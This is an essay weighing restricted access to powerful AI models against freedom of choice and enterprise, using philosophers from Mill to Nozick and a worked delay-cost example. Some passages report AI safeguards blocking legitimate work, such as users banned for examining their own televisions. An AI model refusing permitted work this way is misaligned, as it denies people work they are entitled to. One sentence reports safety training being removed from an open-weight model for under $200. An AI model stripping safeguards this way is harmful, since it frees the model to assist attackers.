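# Restricted access to powerful AI, freedom of choice and enterprise: how the trade-off has been argued

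## How access to an AI system is restricted, and who decides

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the US government's request. OpenAI complained in its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

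Developers and governments have restricted powerful AI systems by holding them back, releasing them in stages, or limiting sales to approved customers. Critics say this takes choices from people who have done nothing wrong and shuts out small firms. Defenders say it prevents serious harm to other people, or gives people time to prepare for it. Whether the harm avoided is worth the lost freedom and business depends on who lost access and for how long, what they could use instead, what harm the restriction was meant to prevent, and whether a milder measure would also have prevented it.

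### The range of access

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model and alter it. If the developer keeps the weights to itself, the model is closed. Customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, and the developer can filter the requests or cut a customer off. If anyone can download the weights, the model is open-weight. People often call such models "open source", though most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private.

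The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access between fully closed and fully open. Four are enough to show what a small developer gains or loses.

| Step | Who can use the model | Inspect the weights | Fine-tune (train further for a special task) | Run offline | Keep using it if the supplier objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | No | No | No | No |
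| Vetted partners | Organisations the supplier approves | No | Only if the supplier offers it | No | No |
| Paid service with safeguards | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | No | Only if the supplier offers it | No | No |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A paid service differs from internal use mostly in who has access and how heavily the supplier filters the answers. A small developer's control over the model hardly changes until the weights are public.

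Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example of vetted access. Security teams and life scientists apply through verification programmes. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, approved customers pay from $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $40 per million received, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

A paid service is open to nearly everyone and relies on safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or divert dangerous requests. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests for help with hacking. Separate programs check each answer as the model produces it and can pause it while a larger model reviews the conversation. If the larger model classifies the answer as prohibited, the user never sees it. Repeated warnings can lead to a review of the whole account. OpenAI concedes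 that these safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate work, since defending a computer network and attacking one can look alike at the start. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers also depend on the supplier, which can block a user at any time and change the model behind the service without notice.

Staged release means making a system available in steps, to more people or in stronger versions, with time between the steps to watch for harm. OpenAI used the phrase in 2019 for its language model GPT-2, whose weights it published in four sizes over nine months. The phrase has since become looser. According to the blog post *Staged release*, it has no precise definition for models that developers offer only as a service, and can mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a few users, or initially leaving out functions such as fine-tuning.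 The GPT-5.6 preview was a staged release, because OpenAI said at the outset that it planned to open the models to everyone within weeks.

Limited release makes a system available only to chosen users, with no promise of general availability. When Anthropic first previewed its Mythos models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), so other users had no date for when they might get access.

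Trusted access gives a stronger or less filtered version of a model to users whose identity and purpose the supplier has checked. In OpenAI's tiered programme for security work, more verification unlocks more capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approved users must still obey the company's usage policies. Trusted access can run alongside a general release. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or weaken its work only in risky areas, and to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2.

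### Why publishing weights cannot be reversed

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy the file. Sites that host models can delete their own copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can still get the file from someone who kept it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can never undo that release.

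Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a company can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. None of this works on a downloaded copy. The safeguards are also easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Anyone who does this can upload the altered version for others to use. Testing the original model before release therefore shows little about the versions that people will later run.

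Licences do not reliably prevent prohibited uses of AI models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

For a small developer building on a downloaded model, however, much of the attraction is that the company that released the model cannot withdraw it, even though this also means a dangerous model cannot be recalled. Solaiman and colleagues note that a firm running a model on its own machines can keep the same version for as long as it likes and depends on no one outside. It can also keep sensitive data in-house.

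### Released is not the same as usable

A developer can make a model available to everyone, yet most people may still be unable to use it. Solaiman and colleagues therefore separate release (whether a developer makes a model available) from access (whether people can use it), and divide access into resourcing, technical usability and utility.

Running an open-weight model mainly takes hardware and money. Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's largest open-weight models, needed at least eight specialised Nvidia chips even in a compressed form. At about $25,000 each in early 2025, the chips cost about $200,000, before servers, electricity and staff. For DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, the chips cost about $256,000. A firm can spend less by renting hardware by the hour or by using a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Some of these smaller models run on a personal computer, with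 some loss of ability. A firm can also pay another company to host the open model. This matters for freedom of choice because a customer whom one host turns away may find another, whereas a closed model's developer can refuse a customer everywhere.

Technical usability covers the skill a person needs to use a system and the tools that reduce that need. Closed models are often easier to use. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) contrasted Llama, which is too expensive for many researchers to run, with ChatGPT, which anyone who can type can use. That ease also helps people with bad intentions. Solaiman's example is the attacker who blew up a Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on the plan with ChatGPT.

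Utility is whether the model does what a given user needs. Llama 3.1 officially supported eight languages. A firm serving Amharic speakers could have freely downloaded either Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek v3, but of the two, only DeepSeek v3's documentation listed Amharic.

Cost and skill keep out criminals as well as honest users. Tse and colleagues argue that the main risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes from well-resourced actors, because few others can run and retrain them. For the same reason, publishing the weights helps a two-person startup less than the word "open" implies, unless another company hosts the model at a price the startup can pay.

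### Who decides, and who loses access

The developer alone often decides who can use an AI system. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because it judged the model too dangerous to release widely. Sometimes a government decides. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company took both offline to comply.

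A supplier can also restrict its own product because a government has asked it to, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the names of its GPT-5.6 partners with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had approved them. When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given any permission, and said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI had said that a staggered launch was not its preference. A customer who wanted to object would have struggled to learn who had made the decision, whereas a formal order shows who issued it and what it requires.

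Toh and Jain think developers decide quickly who gets access but without independent checks, while legislators have more authority but move slowly and make coarse distinctions. They would rather have an independent body set the tiers of access. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, also told CNN that the company should not be the only one deciding who gets its tools.

Restrictions also affect consumers using AI for their own purposes, sometimes by mistake. One OpenAI user reported being banned after using the company's coding assistant to examine Samsung televisions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. An OpenAI engineer called such blocks largely accidental and said a fix was under way. The security consultant Matt Brown, who had met similar refusals, switched to an open-weight model to study a gas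 monitor. Many consumers lack both the skill and the hardware to do the same.

Firms that build products on a model have more at stake. If the supplier withdraws a firm's access, the firm's customers lose something too, and a competitor that still has access gains an advantage unrelated to the quality of its product. A firm that never gets access cannot offer a product built on the model.

Would-be rivals are people who want to use a model to help make another one. Suppliers may block only this use and serve them for every other purpose. TechSpot reported that Fable 5, for instance, diverts requests to an older model if they look like distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. It is hard to tell a rival from a researcher. A Russian news report, *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026),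 describes a doctoral student in Hong Kong who used an open model to write training examples and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, only to send out the jobs and check the results. The student says Anthropic's systems treated this as preparation for a competing model, ended sessions and switched the work to an older version. Anthropic had not commented, so the cause remains unconfirmed. Restrictions on rivals need closer scrutiny than most because the supplier profits from them even if they make no one safer.

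### The safety reasons, and marginal risk

Developers most often cite misuse as their reason for restricting access. Anthropic limits access to Mythos because people could use its skills in cybersecurity and biology to mount cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. The same ability that helps people find and repair software flaws can also help intruders find them.

Another reason to restrict access is to give defenders time to prepare. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. Many owners take far longer than that to install a repair, and their computers remain exposed until they do. If defenders get the model first, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same help. This reason supports delaying wider access, but it weakens as defenders repair the flaws.

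A different worry is loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Limits on customer access address only part of this worry, because a model that no outsider can buy may still be in use inside the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes loss of control more likely than closed release does.

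For each of these dangers, the case for or against a release depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices can break into a test computer using a search engine and older AI models, and that 12 in 100 can do it with a new model. The new model's marginal risk is the 2 extra break-ins. Researchers can estimate this difference with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who do not.

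A weakness of this measure, as Bengio and colleagues point out, is that small additions accumulate. If five successive releases each add 2 successful novices, the total rises from 10 to 20, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Good measurements have also been scarce. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

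The comparison also changes over time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Once an open-weight model of similar ability exists, restricting the closed one prevents less harm. It also burdens users less, because those with the means to run the open-weight model can switch to it.

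## The liberty argument, the enterprise argument and the case for restriction

Critics of restricted access say it takes away people's freedom. This is clear when a government forbids a sale, but less clear when a company declines to sell its own product. For example, a three-person firm that tests hospital networks for security flaws might want a new AI model for the work. The developer might decline to sell to the firm (a refusal). The state might forbid a willing developer to sell (a ban). Or the developer might sell on terms that let it close the firm's account at any time for any reason (a revocable sale).

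Access to AI has been refused, banned and sold on revocable terms. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026 and refused everyone else. The Commerce Department's order in June banned use by foreign nationals. Most paid AI services are sold on terms that let the seller withdraw access. Whether a firm in these situations has lost any freedom depends on what freedom is, and philosophers disagree about that.

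### Negative liberty

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, defined negative liberty as the area in which a person can act without interference from other people. Inability alone does not reduce it, since nobody has coerced a person who cannot jump ten feet into the air. On this view, a ban on selling a model clearly restricts the liberty of both the developer that wants to sell it and the firm that wants to buy it. A developer's refusal to sell looks more like an inability, because the firm could not use the model before the developer built it and still cannot.

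But other people do help to cause the firm's inability to use the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a shopper who has no money for a jacket. If the shopper tries to carry it away, the shopkeeper or the police will step in, so many theorists say that the shopper is unfree as well as poor. Similarly, if the firm took the model's weights without permission, the developer could go to court. On this view, the developer's refusal does restrict the firm's negative liberty, because the law enforces it. But the same reasoning applies to everything that anyone owns and does not sell, so a locked office also restricts the liberty of everyone outside it. A critic of the refusal therefore still has to show that the developer ought to grant access.

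Theorists also disagree about whether failing to help someone can restrict their freedom. Suppose a snowdrift shuts you in your house and a neighbour could easily clear it but does not. Some say you are unable to go out but not unfree. Others say the neighbour restricts your freedom if they can fairly be held responsible for not clearing the snow. A developer can open an account for a firm in minutes, so on this second view, whether a refusal restricts the firm's freedom depends on whether the developer owed it access. A well-founded fear of misuse would be a good reason to refuse, unlike a wish to keep a competitor weak.

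The economist Friedrich Hayek (1981), in *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique*, used a narrower test, under which you coerce people only if your action leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. A seller who offers something at a very high price has still added an option. By the same reasoning, a developer that builds a model and doesn't sell it hasn't coerced anyone. Hayek made exceptions for emergencies, such as when only one doctor can perform a life-saving operation, and for someone who controls all the water in an oasis. In the version of the oasis example that *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes, people have settled there expecting water at a reasonable price, then find they must do whatever the owner of the last spring demands.

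A firm that has built its product around one model is a little like those settlers, more so than a firm asking for access for the first time. But the settlers will die without water, and few startups could claim that they cannot do without any one model while others are on sale. Some libertarians reject even the oasis exception. An article from the Mises Institute argues that the owner may refuse to sell because he did not poison the other springs. By contrast, *Hayek's Constitution of Liberty*, a retrospective on Hayek's book of that name, holds that the right to refuse a customer is critical in competitive markets but open to regulation under monopoly. For people who accept that distinction, the number of developers offering a comparable model matters a great deal.

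When a developer sells a model to only some customers, a firm that is refused it while a competitor gets it may be worse off than if nobody had built the model. That meets one of Hayek's conditions for coercion. But Hayek also required that the coercer be trying to make the victim do something, and a developer that picks 40 partners isn't trying to make the thousands it turns away do anything. On Hayek's account, the excluded firm has suffered a commercial loss but has not been coerced.

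A firm that buys AI access the developer can revoke loses hardly any negative liberty, because it is free for as long as the developer leaves it alone. Berlin noted that negative liberty concerns how much control people face, not who holds it, so the subjects of an easy-going despot may have plenty.

### Freedom as the range of options

In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) focused on what a person can actually choose to do. Standard economics values a set of options by the one the person picks. By that measure, you would lose nothing if a shop removed everything except the item you were going to buy. Sen thought the other options could matter in themselves. On this view, a firm that would have stayed with an older model may still lose something when a developer withholds the new one.

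By this standard, a refusal and a ban of the same length reduce the firm's freedom equally, because they leave it able to do the same things. Sen added that one person's deliberate violation of another's freedom may be especially bad, even if the options are equal, and this could make the ban worse. His standard also counts losses unrelated to restriction, such as when a firm cannot afford the chips to run a large open-weight model that nobody has forbidden it to use.

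The philosopher Ian Carter stays closer to negative liberty. He measures people's freedom by how many combinations of actions other people leave open to them. By this measure, a revocable sale makes a firm less free if the firm would lose its account for criticising the developer in public, because it can use the model or criticise the developer but cannot do both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists of this kind also count the probability of future interference, so a firm with a 20 per cent chance of losing its account next year is already somewhat less free.

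There is no agreed way to count options. If three chatbots do a job equally well, losing one removes a third of the products but almost none of the variety. How much a restriction reduces choice therefore depends heavily on what people could use instead. Losing access to the only model that can find a certain kind of software flaw matters much more than losing one of several good writing assistants.

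### Non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks both approaches miss something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains, Pettit considers people free to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. The standard example is a slave whose kind master may never interfere but could do so at any time.

On this view, the revocable sale is the most worrying of the three. From the first day, the firm depends on a company that can close its account at will, even if the company never does. A refusal creates less dependence, because a firm that never had the model has not built anything on it. Whether a ban is domination depends on how the state makes its decision.

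People who hold this view, called republicans, have two main accounts of when power is arbitrary. On the first, power stops being arbitrary when it is controlled by effective rules that everyone knows. On the second, the people subject to the power must control it, directly or through democratic institutions. A published law with clear criteria and a right of appeal could meet both standards, but a private request from an official to a company would meet neither, even if the company was happy to comply and the official had a good reason.

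Critics say that this standard is impossible to meet, since someone could always interfere with you. One reply is that a power can safely be ignored if nobody would behave differently after learning that its holder was not inclined to use it. But if investors would pay more for a startup after learning that its AI supplier never closes accounts without cause, then the supplier's power matters and already lowers what they will pay.

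Rules can reduce the domination by limiting the supplier's power, for instance by requiring it to give notice and reasons and to allow an appeal. A second supplier or a copy of an open-weight model can also reduce it, by making the customer less dependent. Non-domination cannot be all that matters, though, because a state could regulate every detail of life through well-known rules that nobody abuses, and its citizens would still have very little choice.

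| View of freedom | Refusal | Ban | Revocable sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative liberty | Usually no loss, unless enforcing property counts as interference | Loss for both developer and firm | Little or no loss until the developer closes the account |
| Range of options | Loss, smaller if there is a close substitute | The same loss | More options than before, but insecure ones |
| Non-domination | Little loss, unless the firm already depends on the developer | Loss if officials decide as they please | Loss from the first day, unless rules or rival suppliers limit it |

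Laws that protect computing as a right, such as Montana's 2025 law, limit only what governments may do, so they help against a government ban but not when a company refuses to provide access.

### The enterprise argument

The liberty argument is about what a restriction takes from the people it excludes, while the enterprise argument is about what everyone else loses. The enterprise argument can be set out in six steps.

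1. Nobody knows in advance who will make the best use of a new tool.
2. Some of the best uses will come from a few people whom no gatekeeper would have chosen.
3. To reach those people, the tool must be available to everyone.
4. Society can usually deal with problems as they appear, at less cost than by preventing them in advance.
5. Gatekeepers gain power over everyone else, and this is a danger in itself.
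6. So new technology should be allowed by default, and anyone who wants to restrict it must show why.

In *The Case for Freedom* (FEE, 1960), an extract from *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek argued that a freedom used by only one person in a million may benefit society more than one that everybody uses. He concluded that because we cannot identify that person beforehand, we have to give the freedom to all. He also argued that if we allowed only the uses we know to be good, we would lose the discoveries that make freedom valuable. Restricting AI access to vetted partners has this weakness, because it admits organisations with an established record and excludes people with an unusual idea but no record.

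Hayek's argument is stronger against a ban than against one company's refusal to release its model. Hayek objected to an agency with the exclusive power to stop others from trying, and a developer that keeps its model private leaves others free to build their own. Hayek acknowledged that his argument rests on a prediction that freedom will, on balance, do more good than harm. We do not know who the one-in-a-million inventor or the one-in-a-million attacker will be. Not knowing the attacker matters little for most tools, because one bad user can do only so much damage, but it would matter a lot if a model let one person shut down a country's hospitals.

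Hayek wrote that if we knew how people would use their freedom, the case for it would largely disappear. Econlib (2017) considers this a bad overstatement, because a strong case for freedom would remain even then. Sen similarly distinguishes valuing freedom for its results from valuing it for itself. Someone who cares only about results should accept a restriction if the evidence shows that a release would do more harm than good, while someone who values freedom for itself has reason to object even if the excluded firms would have produced nothing useful.

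Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, supplied the fourth step in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technology by default, and that courts, competition and social habits can sort out most problems later. In his view, policy based on worst cases prevents the best cases from happening. He makes an exception for harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Defenders of restriction usually claim that a few AI models fall under this exception, so they disagree with Thierer less than the phrase "permissionless innovation" suggests.

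### Howard and Brooks on who should hold the power

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, makes the case for the fifth step in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal to license the most capable models. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. He argues that nobody can guarantee people will never use such a thing for harm, so the only way to rule out misuse is to keep the full model from the public and offer a narrow, filtered service in its place.

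But some people will still have the full model, starting with the developer's staff. They can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard expects everyone who wants power to seek full access, by training their own model (for about $100 million at 2023 prices) or by theft, bribery and blackmail. Ordinary people would be left with the filtered version and no way to defend themselves. Howard also thinks that limits on training couldn't be enforced without surveillance of personal computers, because volunteers could pool their machines to train a model.

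Howard would rather regulate what people do with AI. He suggests making those who cause harm liable for it, requiring checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing the equipment an attacker would need, such as machines that print DNA. He also thinks that if the best models were open, people who want to protect others would outnumber and outwork those who want to do harm.

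Filters are useful even though, as Howard rightly says, nobody can make a general-purpose model perfectly safe. A filter that stops nine attackers in ten is worth having. Howard's remedy also depends on defenders acting in time, and securing every DNA printer is, as he admits, a big job. His advice not to rush relied on a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at under 1 per cent. That looks much too relaxed now that Mythos can write a working attack on Windows in 31 minutes. The worry about concentrated power has held up better, because restricting customers does not limit the developer's own use, so each restricted release widens the gap between those inside the company and everyone else.

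In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks argues that powerful open models should be legal unless they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce, and that the evidence for that risk must be reasonably certain. He says we would not ration electricity or the web based on speculation, and should not ration AI that way either. He points out that developers are only one line of defence, since banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair flaws, and DNA suppliers can check their customers. If the best models stay closed, he expects a kind of digital feudalism in which small businesses must rent essential tools from a handful of companies. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, though that figure does not measure how many small firms depend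 on them.

Brooks concedes that filters and closed weights measurably reduce risk at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a dangerous open model may be impossible to withdraw. He would also allow governments to require outside testing before release and a written justification for the decision. But he opposes treating uncertainty as a reason to restrict access.

But uncertainty does not make a risk small. If half the experts you trust put the chance of a disaster at zero and the other half put it at 2 per cent, you should probably act as if it were about 1 per cent. If you wait for strong evidence about an open-weight release, it may arrive only after millions of people have the file. Brooks could answer that almost any new technology has some expert who fears a disaster, and that a society which restricted them all would invent very little. That is a fair point about weak evidence, and it makes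 tests before release more valuable to both sides. Brooks also wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that claim was about the models of 2025 and has to be checked again for each new one.

### Mill on harm and the sale of poisons

The classic case for restriction comes from John Stuart Mill, one of liberty's best-known defenders, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power against people's will only to prevent harm to others. Isaiah Berlin makes a similar point with the saying "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". Patients whose hospital closes after a cyberattack also lose freedom, so restricting access may protect more liberty than it takes away.

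Mill discussed a similar case, the sale of poisons. He thought the state could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but they also need it for useful purposes, which a ban would prevent. He considered such a ban an infringement on the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. He also opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would barely burden honest buyers, but it would leave a record of a murderer's purchase.

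Trusted access is close to Mill's register if anyone who proves who they are can buy the stronger model. It is closer to the certificate he rejected if the supplier decides whose purpose is good enough. But a register works by deterring people who fear arrest, and a hacker in a country that will not extradite has little to fear. It also cannot cover open weights, since nobody has to give a name to copy a file. And a poisoner in Mill's time could kill a few people before the police came, whereas a cyberattack can reach thousands of organisations in a day, so catching the culprit afterwards is less reassuring.

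Mill did not think that protecting people from themselves was a good enough reason to restrict their liberty. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, you may pull them back, since they presumably do not want to fall in. But if there is only a danger, and they know about it, the decision should be theirs, unless they are children. So the harm principle does not justify a model's refusal to help an adult with something risky only to that adult, and a warning would normally be enough.

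A company's reason for a restriction is not always obvious. When OpenAI's systems blocked someone who was examining Samsung televisions, the block made sense if it was meant to protect other people's devices and had caught the wrong person, but it was paternalism if it was meant to stop owners from breaking their own televisions. Mill also denied that losing to a competitor is the kind of harm that justifies restriction, so a developer cannot appeal to the harm principle to stop customers from building a better product.

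### Risk, compensation and the unilateralist's curse

The harm principle does not settle what to do about people who will probably harm no one, a group that includes nearly all buyers of a powerful model. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick discussed this problem using the example of a driver with epilepsy, who may well never have an accident. He thought that others could forbid such a person to drive to make themselves safer, but that they must then compensate the driver for the disadvantage, for example by helping to pay for taxis.

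Applied to AI, Nozick's argument for compensation suggests that a small firm denied a model during a safety delay should be compensated, for example with discounted use of an older model or help with the cost of vetting. Nozick had in mind people whom a ban puts at a disadvantage in ordinary life, not everyone who loses profit, and going without a month-old AI model hardly counts as such a disadvantage. The firm's claim is stronger if its competitors already have the model. Including compensation does not weaken any of the arguments for restriction, yet developers and governments seldom discuss it.

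Another argument is that a harmful release becomes more likely when more people can each decide to make it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose ten laboratories could each publish the weights of an equally dangerous model. Publishing would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of recognising this. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 65 per cent that at least one publishes, even though all ten are careful and mean well. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that each should give weight to the others' judgement, for instance by publishing only if most of them agree.

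In practice the laboratories run similar tests and read the same research, so they will often be right or wrong together, and the true figure would be lower than 65 per cent. The curse can also work in reverse. If ten bodies can each veto a harmless release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, the release has a 65 per cent chance of being blocked. A system in which the developer, a regulator and a security agency must all approve each customer will tend to be too strict for the same reason.

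The unilateralist's curse is worse for open weights because one mistaken release is enough and nobody can undo it. A developer that delays can still release later, so it can be worth waiting even when release looks slightly better today, but only if the developer expects to learn or fix something in the meantime. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if a startup runs out of money before the release.

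### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a new model would earn each of 20,000 small firms $500 a month more than its best current alternative, so that each month of delay costs them $10 million in total. Suppose also that releasing the model immediately would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. The expected cost of this marginal risk is 2 per cent of $2 billion, or $40 million. Finally, suppose that defenders use the delay to repair flaws, and that each month of repairs halves the remaining risk.

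A one-month delay cuts the marginal risk from 2 points to 1. That saves $20 million in expected damage and costs the firms $10 million, so the delay is worth it by $10 million. A second month saves another $10 million and costs $10 million, which is break-even. A third month saves only $5 million, so it does more harm than good. In general, a delay of *d* months is worth it if

marginal risk × $2 billion × (1 − ½^*d*) > $10 million × *d*.

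The table gives the net benefit of the whole delay, in millions of dollars, compared with immediate release.

| Marginal risk | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −5.0 | −21.3 | −50.2 | −110.0 |
| 1 point | 0.0 | −12.5 | −40.3 | −100.0 |
| 2 points | +10.0 | +5.0 | −20.6 | −80.0 |
| 5 points | +40.0 | +57.5 | +38.4 | −20.0 |

With these numbers, a three-month delay is justified only if the marginal risk is more than about 1.7 points. The threshold is about 3 points for a six-month delay and about 6 points for a year's. It rises because most of the safety benefit comes early, while the cost to the firms keeps growing at the same rate. The answer would be different if defenders were slow to start or if the damage were larger. If the damage were $200 billion, even a marginal risk of 0.1 points would justify a year's delay.

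Suppose someone else publishes a similar open-weight model, and the marginal risk of this one falls from 2 points to 0.5. Every delay in the table then does more harm than good if the lost earnings stay the same. But some firms can switch to the open model, which reduces those losses. If they fall by half, a one-month delay does as much good as harm, and a longer one still does more harm than good.

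A milder measure can also change the answer. Suppose registering buyers would halve the original 2-point risk and cost the firms $2 million in paperwork. The net benefit would be $18 million, more than any delay in that row would produce. With the register in place, only 1 point of risk would remain, and adding a month's delay would only break even.

The obvious weakness is that the damage and the probability are guesses, and different reasonable guesses can lead to opposite answers. The average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. An average loss of $500 a month might mean that every firm earns slightly less, or that most notice nothing and a few go bankrupt.

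### Why some people reject the calculation

Someone who believes in individual rights may object to adding up losses and gains across people. As Sen describes it, Nozick treated rights as constraints on what anyone may do to a person, not as quantities to add up and maximise. In Nozick's view there are only separate people, and no single being called society that suffers a loss in one place to enjoy a gain in another. The $10 million in the example is made up of losses of $500 each to 20,000 different firms, and the firms that paid are not the ones spared the damage.

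If we refuse to add up gains and losses across people, whether to release the model depends on who has which rights. If the developer owns the model and has promised it to nobody, it is entitled to refuse to sell, even if release would have the greater net benefit. If the developer and the firm have a right to trade, the state is not entitled to stop them just because delay would have the greater net benefit. And if the patients in the hospital have a right not to face the extra danger, no amount of profit for 20,000 firms can justify exposing them to it.

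Risk makes this hard to apply, because almost everything people do exposes others to some small risk. Driving would be forbidden if every such risk violated a right, but if no risk did, people would be free to play Russian roulette on strangers. Nozick's compensation rule was meant to avoid both results. He also left open whether rights could be overridden to prevent a catastrophe, which is the situation defenders of restriction have in mind.

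Sen also objected that if rights only forbid interfering with others, they do not require anyone to act when a third person is about to interfere. Yet someone who valued those rights would want to protect them. He proposed counting violations of rights as bad outcomes in themselves and weighing them along with everything else. Rights would again be weighed against other considerations, but the harm of a cyberattack or a ban on trade would include the violation of rights as well as the money lost.

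### The proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries judge limits on rights with a proportionality test of four questions. They can reject a restriction for failing any one of them, and they weigh the competing interests only in the last.

Preventing serious harm to others is a legitimate aim for a restriction, but protecting a developer from competition is not. Protecting adults from themselves is a doubtful aim, for the reasons Mill gave. Companies and officials can have several motives, so it helps to look at the details of a restriction. If a rule blocks only uses that threaten the supplier's business, safety is probably not the whole explanation.

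Whether restricting a model serves its aim depends mostly on marginal risk. Withholding the model does little good if attackers can download an equally capable one. Delaying wider release to help defenders is also of little use if they do not have the model, or if they have it and repair nothing.

**Would a milder measure do?** A supplier might keep a register of buyers, filter only the most dangerous requests, or set an end date for the restriction. Brooks would add measures outside the AI industry, such as checks on customers who order DNA. The milder measure has to work about as well as the restriction. If it is less burdensome but leaves more danger, the choice between them belongs under the last question. In the worked example, the register leaves 1 point of the original 2-point risk and a three-month delay leaves a quarter of a point, so the register does not rule out the delay at this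 stage.

**Does the gain justify the loss?** The answer depends on the calculation and on things it leaves out, such as who bears the cost, whether they are compensated, and how much power the restriction gives to those who keep access. Judged only by the numbers, the three-month delay in the worked example fails this test, because it prevents $15 million more in expected damage than the register but costs the firms $28 million more. Nozick would object to this question but could accept the other three, which can rule out a restriction without adding up different people's losses.

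Hayek would have objected on different grounds. He wanted the state to use coercion only under general rules, known beforehand and equal for all, because letting officials use it whenever they judged it necessary would put everyone at the mercy of their opinions. That standard would allow a rule that any firm can buy access once it passes a published identity check, but not a list of customers that officials approve one by one, even if every customer on it is well chosen. Theorists of republican liberty would say much the same. The four questions therefore work better for writing a rule than for deciding each customer's case.

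The test was designed for states, and a private company does not normally have to justify turning a customer away. The case for asking it to do so is stronger when it acts at a government's request or when its customers have no other supplier. A delay that passes the test in April may fail it by September, once defenders have repaired the worst flaws or a comparable open model has appeared, so a restriction with no review date can remain in force after it is no longer justified.

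## GPT-2's staged release in 2019

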